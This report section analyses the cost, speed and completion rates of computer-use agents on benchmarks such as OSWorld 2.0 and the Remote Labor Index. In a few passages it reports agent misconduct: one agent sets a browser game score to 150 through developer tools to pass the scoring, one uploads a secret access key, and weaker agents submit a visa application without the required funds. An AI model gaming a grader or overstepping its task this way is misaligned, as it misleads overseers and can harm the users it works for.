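The full price applies here because dropping a screenshot changes the history, and the provider can't reuse its stored work on anything after the change, including all the remaining screenshots. Keeping all fifty screenshots with caching costs $1.73, so a limit of three saves only 26 cents, and a limit of ten costs more than twice as much as keeping everything. A harness can reduce this problem by removing old screenshots several at a time, which leaves the history unchanged between removals.

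A shorter history can also make the agent take more steps. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 51 tasks that included web searches, shopping and editing files. When they cut the limit on screenshots in its history from ten to three, average use rose from 1.64 million tokens per task to 1.76 million. Each step used about 8% fewer tokens, but the agent took 16% more steps, an average of 78.0 per task instead of 67.1. The researchers think it had to find its place on the screen again more often.

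Its completion rate fell from 35.3% to 33.3%, a difference of one task. Results for some types of task changed much more. Completed file-editing tasks fell from three of nine to none, while completed file searches rose from two of seven to four. With so few tasks, a second trial could easily produce different totals. The researchers also counted every token in full, with no saving from caching.

Fan and colleagues found that a shorter history did save tokens. Their agent used an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and could call text-based tools as well as click. They ran it five times on each of 309 OSWorld tasks. Keeping two screenshots instead of four cut average input from 337,000 to 226,000 tokens and lowered the completion rate from 34.5% to 30.6%.

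Dividing tokens by the completion rate makes the two experiments comparable. Fan's agent needed about 739,000 input tokens per completed task instead of 977,000, a saving of 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed about 5.3 million tokens instead of 4.6 million. Part of the difference may be that Fan's agent had to stop after 50 steps, so it could take fewer extra actions to make up for missing history. It also kept the text results of its tool calls, which recorded some of what the missing screenshots would have shown.

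Much of the accuracy lost in Fan's experiment seems to have been lost because the model wasn't used to the shorter history. The researchers trained it further while keeping two screenshots and dropping the one that follows a successful tool call. On 235 tasks outside the training set, it then did as well as the original agent, at 53% of the input cost. Most buyers of commercial models can't retrain them, so they have to try different history limits on their own tasks and count the tokens for whole runs.

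Shorter histories also benefit the provider, which has to hold the stored work in a chip's memory. Bai and colleagues cite a case in which five screenshots took up more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100 chip.

### Several actions per step

An agent doesn't need a new screenshot after every action. To enter the date on the expense claim, it can click on the box, type the date and press Enter in a single step. If grouping actions this way cut the run from 50 steps to 25, the model would read 650,000 tokens instead of 2.55 million.

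Aggarwal and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra at its "xhigh" effort setting with and without grouping several actions into one step. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 91.6% either way. Without grouping, it took 16.5 steps and 183 seconds per task. With grouping, it took 7.1 steps and 127 seconds, even though it performed slightly more actions in total.

The benefit of grouping actions depends on how well the model can predict how the screen will change. An agent that takes several actions without checking the screen between them may keep typing after a pop-up has covered the form. With grouping, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, became faster and more accurate at its maximum effort setting, but slower and slightly less accurate at the next setting down.

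A better method can save more steps than grouping does. GPT-6 Astra successfully tidied a column of film titles in a spreadsheet in all five runs. In the longest run, it entered formulas for successive rows separately, which took seven steps and 97 seconds. In the shortest, it selected the whole column and entered one formula, which took two steps and 40 seconds.

### Reasoning effort and smaller models

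Higher reasoning effort makes each step more expensive, but it can shorten the run. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 1,598 tokens per task at low effort and 4,125 at medium. But medium effort cut the number of model calls from 56 to 33, the time from 492 seconds to 268 and the cost from $1.40 to $0.59. The score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort the agent kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations.

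The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at low effort, and medium effort doubled its cost without improving the score. Aggarwal and colleagues advise starting with low or medium effort and raising it only when tests show a gain.

Changing the model can make a much larger difference to the bill.

| Model and effort | Average score | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.708 |
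| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.108 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds | $0.531 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 seconds | $0.390 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 81.6% | 161 seconds | $0.029 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 seconds | $0.011 |

*Results from cua-speedrun on 50 OSWorld tasks. Costs exclude the virtual machine.*

Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the best GPT-6 Astra result in the same time for less than a sixth of the cost. GPT-6 Astra's scores at low effort varied by about two points across repeated tests, so small gaps between scores mean little. These tasks are short, and the same Gemini setting scored only 35.3% on the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

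The harness also affects cost and score. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 61.8% to 75.6% in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, and the cost rose from 1.1 cents to 2.5 cents. At high effort, Codex raised the cost from 2.9 cents to 7.6 cents, and the score was two points lower.

### Time as a cost

In 2025 computer-use agents were far slower than people. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two leading open-source agents, GTA1 and Agent S2, on 39 OSWorld tasks. In one task, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. The researchers estimate that a person with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds.

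Almost all of the delay came from calls to large models. Agent S2 spent 53% of its time planning actions and 34% reviewing their results, while GTA1 spent 75% planning and 23% choosing among alternative plans. Taking screenshots and performing actions took about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's. Late steps took up to three times as long as early ones because the model had to process a longer history before it started to answer.

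To see how many steps were avoidable, two computer science graduate students wrote the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of the 369 tasks. They checked each other's work and performed every sequence on the benchmark's virtual machine to confirm it passed. They also grouped actions that a person could do from a single look at the screen. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 actions but only 4.5 groups.

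The study's first version, from 2025, reported that the best agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The 2026 revision puts the range at 2.7 to 4.3, but this ratio doesn't measure steps alone. The researchers divided the best agent's completion rate, 41.4%, by an efficiency score of 15.6% for separate actions or 9.6% for groups. The efficiency score is

(1/n) Σ rₜ·(hₜ/aₜ) × (1 − f/L)

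where n is the number of tasks, rₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 if it fails, hₜ and aₜ are the numbers of steps in the students' sequence and the agent's run, f is the average number of steps on failed tasks, and L is the step limit. Suppose that an agent completes 40% of tasks in exactly twice the necessary steps and uses half of its limit on the tasks it fails. Its efficiency score is 40% × ½ × ½, or 10%, and the ratio is four. The revised range therefore overstates the extra steps in successful runs.

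Agents have become much faster since then. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 86 and 90 seconds per task at low effort. The original OSWorld study gives a typical human time of 112 seconds, but that figure covers the full set of 369 tasks, so the comparison is rough. The model and harness still accounted for 85% of GPT-6 Astra's time. Much of the difference in time between models comes from how many tokens they write. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at medium, but it wrote 3.5 times as many tokens and took 141 seconds, compared with 90.

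When researchers replaced the fixed two-second pause after each action with faster software that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra's average run grew from 89.5 seconds to 99.0, and its model cost rose from 53 cents to 91. The software cut the time spent on actions and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but screenshots sometimes arrived before the program had reacted. After choosing "Save As", for instance, the agent saw no dialog box and asked for another screenshot, which came 5.8 seconds later. Waiting two seconds on a machine that rents for 10 cents an hour costs less than a hundredth of a cent, while each extra screenshot requires another model call.

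Whether a faster agent is worth more money depends on whether anyone is waiting for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort costs 42 cents less per task than GPT-6 Astra at low effort but takes about 38 seconds longer. If an employee whose time costs $1 a minute waits for the result, the extra time costs 63 cents, so GPT-6 Astra is cheaper overall. If the employee does other work in the meantime, Gemini is cheaper.

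## Judging how much of a computer job an agent finishes

OSWorld's tasks take a person about two minutes each, but most of the work that companies pay for takes longer and involves several programs. An agent that rarely fails at short tasks may still finish few long ones, and the cost of each finished task then includes the cost of the failed runs.

### Short tasks and long jobs

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced these short tasks. The best model then completed 12.24% of them, and people completed 72.36%. A program inspects the computer at the end of each run, so an agent can pass by an unexpected route, as Epoch AI points out. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and an agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done. In July 2025 the OSWorld team repaired faulty tasks and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. By August 2026 the leading agent completed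 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The team keeps revising the instructions, which makes scores from different dates harder to compare, but revisions are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified but 20.6% of those in OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark whose median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

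A buyer can't calculate an agent's score on long jobs from its score on short tasks. If a 1.6-hour job were just 48 two-minute tasks, each with an independent 83.5% chance of success, the chance of finishing all of them would be 0.835^48, or about one in 5,700. Opus 4.8 did far better than that, perhaps because agents can correct some early mistakes and because most of their failures on short tasks are of a few kinds. But long jobs also need abilities that two-minute tasks hardly test, such as applying a rule the agent read an hour earlier.

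### What OSWorld 2.0 tests

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and about 70% of them take a skilled person more than an hour. Roughly two-thirds require at least two programs or websites. The researchers host their own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking, team chat and visa applications, so that they can reset and inspect every record. In some tasks, new messages arrive halfway through and change the requirements. In others, the agent has to notice that something is missing and ask a simulated user about it.

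One task is a longer version of the train claim. The agent follows a PDF guide to an old expenses website, finds receipts in an email account and matches them to bank charges. It has to look up the employee's details in an earlier report, respond to a new email and ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits the claim.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, such as the right amount in a field or the right document attached. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes, with some checkpoints counting more than others. An agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. Ordinary programs do most of the checking. A language model judges matters such as whether an edited picture looks right, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

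Two people completed each task before release, and the researchers ran several agents to find loopholes in the scoring. But a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, after learning the professional software from tutorials and documentation. Annotators also supplied the human times, so an experienced bookkeeper might do the bookkeeping tasks faster, and would then cost less than an estimate based on the published times.

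### Most runs leave the job unfinished

Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and achieved a partial score of 54.8%. Completed tasks count as 100% in the partial score, so the unfinished ones must have averaged about 43%. The value of partly finished work depends on the job. A person can add the missing entries to a half-finished reading list, but a visa application with a wrong date may be worthless until someone finds the mistake.

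Much of the difference between strong agents is in whether they pass the last few checkpoints of a task. GPT-5.5 wrote 37,000 output tokens per task, compared with 224,000 for Opus 4.8, and its partial score of 49.5% was about five points lower. But GPT-5.5 fully completed only 13.0% of the tasks.

The agents could take up to 500 steps per task, and they would have compared very differently under a lower limit. With 150 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's partial score was 20.3% and GPT-5.5's was 46.7%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). With 500 steps, they were almost level at 49.1% and 49.5%.

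Completion fell sharply as tasks grew longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models plotted completed more than 10% of the tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer tasks. Completion rates were well below 50% even for the shortest tasks, so a 50% time horizon for this kind of work would be less than 45 minutes. On METR's tasks, by contrast, even the older GPT-5 had a horizon of more than two hours.

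Short tasks can also be hard for agents. Yuan and colleagues called a task easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%, and hard if they averaged below 30%. Of the tasks that people can do in less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may never manage it.

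### Where the agents go wrong

The agents could generally click buttons and write code. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents lost track of instructions, overlooked new information, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. The agents spent less than 7% of their steps recovering from or repairing mistakes.

In the expenses task, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the right evidence but submitted a claim with wrong details for the daily allowance and the attachments. In another task, a manager's chat messages changed the budget and the approved supplier while the agent was filling in a purchase order. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval in the messages.

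A third task involves a visa document for a study programme that costs $18,000. The financial certificate on file shows only $12,000, so the agent should stop and ask the user for more evidence. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway.

More reasoning won't necessarily fix such errors. With the moving pop-up, the agent correctly locates the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives, and reasoning for longer only adds to the delay.

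Some mistakes are also hard for a person to notice. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes a vaccine-booking task in which the patient's first name is "Jeniffer". GPT-5.6 Sol typed "Jennifer" four times. The website accepted it each time, and the confirmation page looked like a success.

An agent can finish the visible job and still do damage elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that uploaded a software project along with a secret access key. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a machine with 398 megabytes free and left it with no storage. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, for instance by extracting information directly from the browser. Such side effects belong in the expected cost of mistakes, even when the agent passes every checkpoint.

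### Cost per completed task

The cost per completed task is the average cost of a run divided by the completion rate. For Opus 4.8, that is $72.40 / 0.206, or about $351. For GPT-5.5, it is $25.50 / 0.130, or about $196. At an illustrative wage of $50 an hour, a person would cost $80 for 1.6 hours.

| Model | Partial score | Completion rate | Cost per run | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
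| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | $22.30 | $269 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% | $6.60 | $143 |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | $2.40 | $52 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% | $3.80 | $136 |

*Results on OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, with approximate costs. The first three models could group several actions into one step.*

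The $80 figure is only a rough benchmark because it uses the median human time, while the agents' costs are averages. A few very long tasks could push the average human cost above $80, but it would have to be more than twice that to reach GPT-5.5's cost.

Each further percentage point of completion also took many more tokens than earlier ones. GPT-5.5 reached about 14% in its best settings with 37,000 output tokens per task, or fewer than 3,000 per point. Moving from there to Opus 4.7 and then to Opus 4.8 took roughly 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per additional point.

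Opus 4.8 cost $38.80 more per run than Opus 4.7 and completed 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks, which is about $1,600 for each additional completed task. That estimate is very uncertain because 2.4 points is only two or three of the 108 tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Why a weak model can look cheapest

MiniMax M3, an open model from a Chinese company, completed only about five of the 108 tasks, but it has the lowest cost per completed task in the table. At $52, it appears cheaper than the person.

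The $52 average is misleading because retrying doesn't help with jobs that an agent always fails. Suppose MiniMax M3 always completes the same five tasks and never completes the other 103. Each of the five then costs $2.40, and the model can't complete the rest at any price.

A company that needs all 108 jobs done could have an agent try each job once and pay people to do whatever it fails to finish.

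| First attempt | Cost of agent runs | Jobs left for people | Cost of those jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 108 | $8,640 | $8,640 |
| MiniMax M3 | $259 | 103 | $8,240 | $8,499 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,754 | 94 | $7,520 | $10,274 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $7,819 | 86 | $6,880 | $14,699 |

*Illustrative costs at $80 for each job that a person does. Checking cost is extra.*

MiniMax M3 saves the company less than 2%, and even this estimate is probably too high, because agents mostly finish the shorter jobs, which cost less than $80 each for a person to do. If the five jobs would each take a person 45 minutes, the agent saves $187.50 of labour for $259 of computation. The company also has to pay someone to work out which five results are good.

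The stronger models finish more work, but at these prices the extra work isn't worth the money. GPT-5.5 completes about nine more jobs than MiniMax M3, at about $277 per extra job. Opus 4.8 completes about eight more than GPT-5.5, at about $633 per extra job.

The agents' successes do seem to follow a pattern. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* fits 1,835 individual results with the formula

P = σ(θ − z + c)

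where P is the chance of success, θ is the agent's ability, z is the task's difficulty, c is an adjustment for the test conditions, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the total into a probability. The lab fitted the formula to 80% of the results and tried it on the rest. If one takes a random success and a random failure from the remaining results, the formula gives the success the higher probability about 94% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences between agents, but it suggests that a company could learn which jobs to give an agent. It would then pay only for runs with a reasonable chance of success.

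### Scores since June 2026

Newer models do much better. In early September, Yutori's list of reported partial scores had Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed every checkpoint on 41.7% of the tasks. That is about twice the best completion rate in June.

Agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes simulations in which the model took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task takes a person 96 minutes. The same tests gave GPT-5.6 Sol a partial score of 65.7%, three points higher than OpenAI had previously reported, so small differences in score between models deserve little weight.

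Simular, which sells a computer-use agent called Sai, reports both completion rates and costs. Sai uses several models, including cheaper, specialized ones for tasks such as finding a button on the screen. It writes short programs to carry out many actions at once, and it keeps the start of its history unchanged for as long as possible to get the lower price for cached input.

| Agent | Benchmark version | Completion rate | Cost per run | Cost per completed task |
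|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OSWorld 2.0 | 23.1% | $26.62 | $115 |
| Sai | OSWorld 2.0 | 28.3% | $15.70 | $56 |
| Sai | OSWorld 2.1 | 41.7% | $14.34 | $34 |

*Simular's figures from August and October 2026. The last column is the cost per run divided by the completion rate.*

These are a vendor's own figures, and one adviser to the OSWorld 2.0 researchers is affiliated with the company. Simular has published the records of its OSWorld 2.1 runs, so others can examine them.

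Sai's score rose from 28.3% to 41.7%, but the benchmark also changed, so the rise doesn't measure Sai's improvement alone. Changes to the scoring can alter a result considerably. In a browser game task, for example, Opus 4.7 used the browser's developer tools to set the game score to 150. An older version of the scoring program accepted this, but the current one gives zero to any run that opens those tools.

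At $50 an hour, the $34 that Sai costs per finished job would pay for about 41 minutes of a person's time. Sai is therefore cheaper, before the cost of checking, if the jobs it finishes would take a person more than 41 minutes on average. For a batch of 108 jobs, Sai would cost $1,549 and leave 63 jobs for people. If a person costs $80 per job, the total would be $6,589, or 24% less than using people alone. If the jobs Sai finishes would take a person only 45 minutes each, the saving shrinks to about $139.

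A benchmark completion rate also doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed every time it repeats a job. Simular acknowledges that customers need the hundredth run to work as well as the first.

The October results may already understate what agents can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use at lower cost, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models generate output up to 30% faster than the previous ones, at a lower price.

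### Freelance projects

Most tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are invented, but the Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers did for pay. This benchmark, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale AI says the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost about $200. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, a price and a finished product.

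In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an agent attempts the whole project from the brief, and human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The evaluators aim to apply the standard of a paying client, so a project that is almost right can still count as a failure.

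The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% between October 2025 and July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Claude Fable 5 set the new record. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

A success rate of 16.1% means the agent completed about 39 of the 240 projects, but those projects may not account for 16.1% of the money. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600, which is three times the median of $200. A few expensive projects therefore account for much of the total. If the 39 completed projects were worth $200 each, they would add up to $7,800, or about 5% of the total.

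The same rate limits what a buyer should pay for an attempt. With a 16.1% chance of success on a $200 project, a run is worth $32.20 on average. That amount has to cover the computation and the time someone needs to decide whether an 11-hour piece of work is good enough. For a $2,000 project with the same chance of success, the limit would be $322.

The index leaves out much of what a freelancer does, such as responding to clients who change their minds, explain what they meant or ask for revisions. The projects also come from the freelance market, so they may not resemble the work of an employee who spends years with the same customers and computer systems.

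### Work that experts compare blind

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, gives a more favourable picture. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals who drew on their own work and had an average of 14 years' experience. The outputs are mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert sees the task and ranks two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a professional.

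In September 2025, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). That test used 220 of the tasks. OpenAI's later results raised the top rate to roughly 74%.

The most recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a separate version in which Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses Elo ratings, a chess system that ranks contestants by their results against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The three are practically level, since a ten-point lead on the standard Elo scale means winning about 51% of comparisons. The ratings don't measure the share of tasks on which a model matches a professional, so they can't be compared directly with the 74%.

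Agents probably do better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index partly because language models have had far more practice at writing reports than at making animations or architectural drawings. A buyer working out the cost per completed task can't use GDPval results as a completion rate. An expert may prefer a report that contains a serious error, and a report ranked second may still be good enough to use. The rate of wins and ties also doesn't distinguish a slightly worse report from one that would lose the company a customer.

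Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could take over a whole occupation. An accounts assistant, for instance, also has to notice that an invoice never arrived, find out who has it and decide whether to delay a payment. OSWorld 2.0 covers a little of this kind of work. Requirements change midway in 10 of its 108 tasks, and six test whether the agent asks the user for help.

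## Making repeated computer work cheaper

Much of the cost of a computer-use run comes from reading the screen again after every step. An agent that can get the same data without rereading the screen can avoid most of that cost. If a job repeats every week, a company may also be able to stop paying for a model to work through it each time.

### Four ways to do one job

An agent can file the train claim by clicking through the expenses website. If the website has an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that it accepts from other software, the agent can instead send a single request with the amount, the category and the photograph. If the agent has access to the underlying files or database, it can read or change them with a few lines of code. After an agent has filed a few claims, a model can turn the procedure into a script, an ordinary program that takes the details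 of a claim and repeats the steps.

| Method | When it is available | How it tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the screen | For almost any program a person can use | The agent can't find a setting, does steps in the wrong order or stops too early |
| Calling an API | When someone has built one that covers the job | A command is missing or behaves differently from its documentation |
| Writing code | When the agent can reach the files, database or page structure | The agent edits the wrong file, or the information exists only on the screen |
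| Running a script | When the same procedure recurs with different details | The interface changes, or a new case doesn't fit the steps |

Companies often have agents work through the screen because they have no alternative. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs* compares the two methods on one admin panel. Reflex has a commercial interest in that result, but it also explains that companies pay the higher price because most teams have more than 20 internal tools, and building an API for each is a separate engineering project. Microsoft's *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025), as The Decoder summarises it, recommends screen agents for old systems without APIs, mobile apps, which often restrict outside access, and visual jobs such as testing an interface. It recommends combining the two methods where an API covers only part of a system.

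### Commands are only as good as their coverage

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, to do either through the screen or with a ready-made set of commands for each program. GPT-5.4 was the best screen agent, completing 59.1% of the tasks, but it completed 24.3% with commands. The best command agent, the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%.

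Most of the shortfall came from the commands. The researchers examined 80 failed command runs and attributed 94% to commands that were missing or didn't work as described. Repairing the commands raised the completion rate to 69.3%. That is an upper limit, because the researchers chose what to repair using the scoring program's requirements, which a company wouldn't have.

Whether the screen agent or the command agent did better depended on the program. The best screen agent completed 88.2% of web tasks, compared with 35.3% for the best command agent. On text documents, the command agent completed 64.1% and the screen agent 51.3%. The command agent was also faster overall, averaging about three minutes per task compared with nearly eight for the screen agent.

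An agent that can write its own code depends less on commands that someone else has written. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed list of tools that each perform one operation with a command line where the agent could run any code. It also tested a compromise in which the model writes short programs that can call only the tools on the list. The paper used two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with its own services and 17 artificial coworkers, and APEX-Agents consists of work in banking, consulting and law.

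| Benchmark | What the agent could use | Completion rate | Cost per run | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Fixed tools, one call at a time | 24.1% | $1.20 | $4.98 |
| TheAgentCompany | Programs that call fixed tools | 29.9% | $0.64 | $2.14 |
| TheAgentCompany | Command line | 50.6% | $0.37 | $0.73 |
| APEX-Agents | Fixed tools, one call at a time | 24.2% | $0.73 | $3.02 |
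| APEX-Agents | Programs that call fixed tools | 22.3% | $0.61 | $2.74 |
| APEX-Agents | Command line | 30.0% | $0.48 | $1.60 |

*Results for Claude Opus 4.8.*

The researchers wrote the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, so a better list might narrow the gap there. The command line is also riskier, because an agent that can run any code can do any damage possible on that machine. Mak and colleagues recommend the command line where a company can isolate the machine. They recommend programs that call the listed tools where security rules require an approved list.

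### Code first, screen when necessary

Some information is easier to reach in a file than on a screen. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, and the rows above it may be out of view. A short program can read the file's exact contents. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a harness around this idea and tested it with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0.

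StateAct's main agent looks for where each program stores its data and works on that data with code, without a mouse or keyboard. For websites, it calls a helper that reads the page's structure as text. If it finds no such route, or the task requires something like dragging an object across a canvas, it calls another helper that operates the screen. It needed the screen helper on 28 of the 108 tasks. Each helper starts with an empty history and returns a short report, which keeps screenshots out of the main agent's history.

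| Opus 4.8 agent | Completion rate | Partial score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's standard harness | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% | about $7.80 |
| StateAct, with the main agent operating the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% | not reported |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% | not reported |

StateAct costs about a ninth as much per run as the standard harness, and it cuts the cost per completed task from $351 to $29. It makes more calls to the model, 155 per task instead of 103, so each call must be much cheaper. It produces 100,000 output tokens per task instead of 224,000, and text from a file usually takes fewer input tokens than a series of screenshots.

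The gain in completed tasks is less certain than the saving, because it amounts to about seven tasks out of 108. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the two harnesses scored almost the same, at 78.4% and 77.3%.

The command-line result shows that code alone isn't enough, but it doesn't measure how much the screen contributes, because the command-line version also lacked the other helpers and StateAct's final check. In that check, a separate agent that sees only the instructions and the machine decides whether the work is finished. In one task, this agent found that only 8 of 14 events were in the calendar and sent the main agent back to add the rest.

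The final check is much better at catching missing or unsaved work than wrong answers. Only 28 of the 96 results it approved were fully correct. If the main agent misreads a source, the checker tends to misread it the same way.

Even so, changing the harness can determine whether the model is worth using. In the earlier example of 108 jobs at $80 each, trying Opus 4.8 first raised the total from $8,640 to $14,699. With StateAct, the runs would cost $842 and leave 79 jobs for people, for a total of $7,162, which is 17% less than using people alone. This total excludes the cost of identifying which 29 jobs the agent finished.

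### Success and cost may not converge together

If agents keep getting better at using screens, companies may have less reason to build other interfaces for them, such as APIs. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) argue in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that a sufficiently capable agent should succeed as often through a screen as through an API. They tested recent Gemini Flash models on four kinds of task, including navigating a simulated building and marking a described object in a video. The models scored higher through the screen on two and lower on the other two, and the largest gap was four points.

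The researchers built the software for these tasks themselves and gave the agent the same operations through the screen and through APIs. An old accounting system with settings buried in menus could be much harder to operate. But Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a NeoCognition benchmark on which the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

Neither result shows whether the costs have converged. Aggarwal and Welleck accept that "efficiency may differ" and report no costs. There is good reason to expect a cost gap to remain, because one API request can replace a dozen clicks and their screenshots, and its reply may be a few lines of text.

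The difference in dollars between using a screen and using an API may matter more than the ratio. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost an average of 10.8 cents per short OSWorld task. If an API eliminated that cost but took an engineer 40 hours to build at $75 an hour, the company would need about 28,000 runs to recover the $3,000. Cheaper screen agents therefore weaken the case for building APIs by hand, even if using the screen still costs many times more per task.

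### When a script pays for itself

A model can write a script for far less than $3,000, so the number of uses needed to recover the cost can be much smaller. That number is

C / s

where C is the cost of making the script and s is the saving each time someone uses it. The script still needs one short call to a model, which picks out details such as the date and title of a calendar event from the request. If it fails, an agent has to do the job instead. The saving per use is therefore

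s = (1 − q)c − m

where c is the cost of an agent run, q is the chance that the script fails, and m is the cost of the short model call.

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, measured these quantities for seven procedures on phones, desktops and websites, using three inexpensive models. A model wrote each script from the records of three completed agent runs. The script then had to repeat all three jobs, and if it failed, the model could repair it up to nine times.

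Eleven of 20 attempts produced a working script. These scripts cost at least 93% less per use than the agent and paid for themselves within 2 to 16 uses, or 5 to 19 if the company also had to pay for the three original runs.

| Procedure | Tokens used to make the script | Uses needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a contact | 137,000 | 1.4 |
| Post a comment on a forum | 437,000 | 3.6 |
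| Delete a note | 144,000 | 4.3 |
| Save a memo | 473,000 | 6.8 |
| Add a calendar event | 3,424,000 | 10.9 |

*Successful attempts with GLM 5.3 Flash, excluding the original agent runs. Token counts are adjusted for the different prices of input, cached input and output.*

Failed attempts used many tokens because the model often tried many repairs before giving up. With GLM 5.3 Flash, two failed attempts used 5.6 million tokens, more than the 4.6 million used by all five successes.

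Suppose a company adds training sessions to a shared calendar and pays $1 per million of these adjusted tokens. The calendar script costs $3.42 to make and saves about 31 cents per use. If the training programme ends after six more sessions, the script has saved only $1.88, and the company has spent $1.54 more than if it had kept using the agent. If the programme runs for another 50 sessions, the script saves $12.28 more than it cost to make.

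The company also has to allow for failed attempts, since it doesn't know in advance which scripts will work. If 55% of attempts succeed and each failure costs $3, it should expect to pay about $2.45 for failures per working script. The script then needs about 19 uses, instead of 11, to pay for itself. Changes to the calendar app could also break the script. If that happens after eight uses on average, the company loses money on it even if the training sessions never stop.

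Paying people to maintain the scripts could cost more than any of this. Half an hour of an employee's time at $50 an hour would cancel the savings from 80 uses. Ming and colleagues leave that cost out, and they assume that someone notices when a script fails. If a script enters the wrong date and nobody notices, the mistake could cost far more than the script saves.

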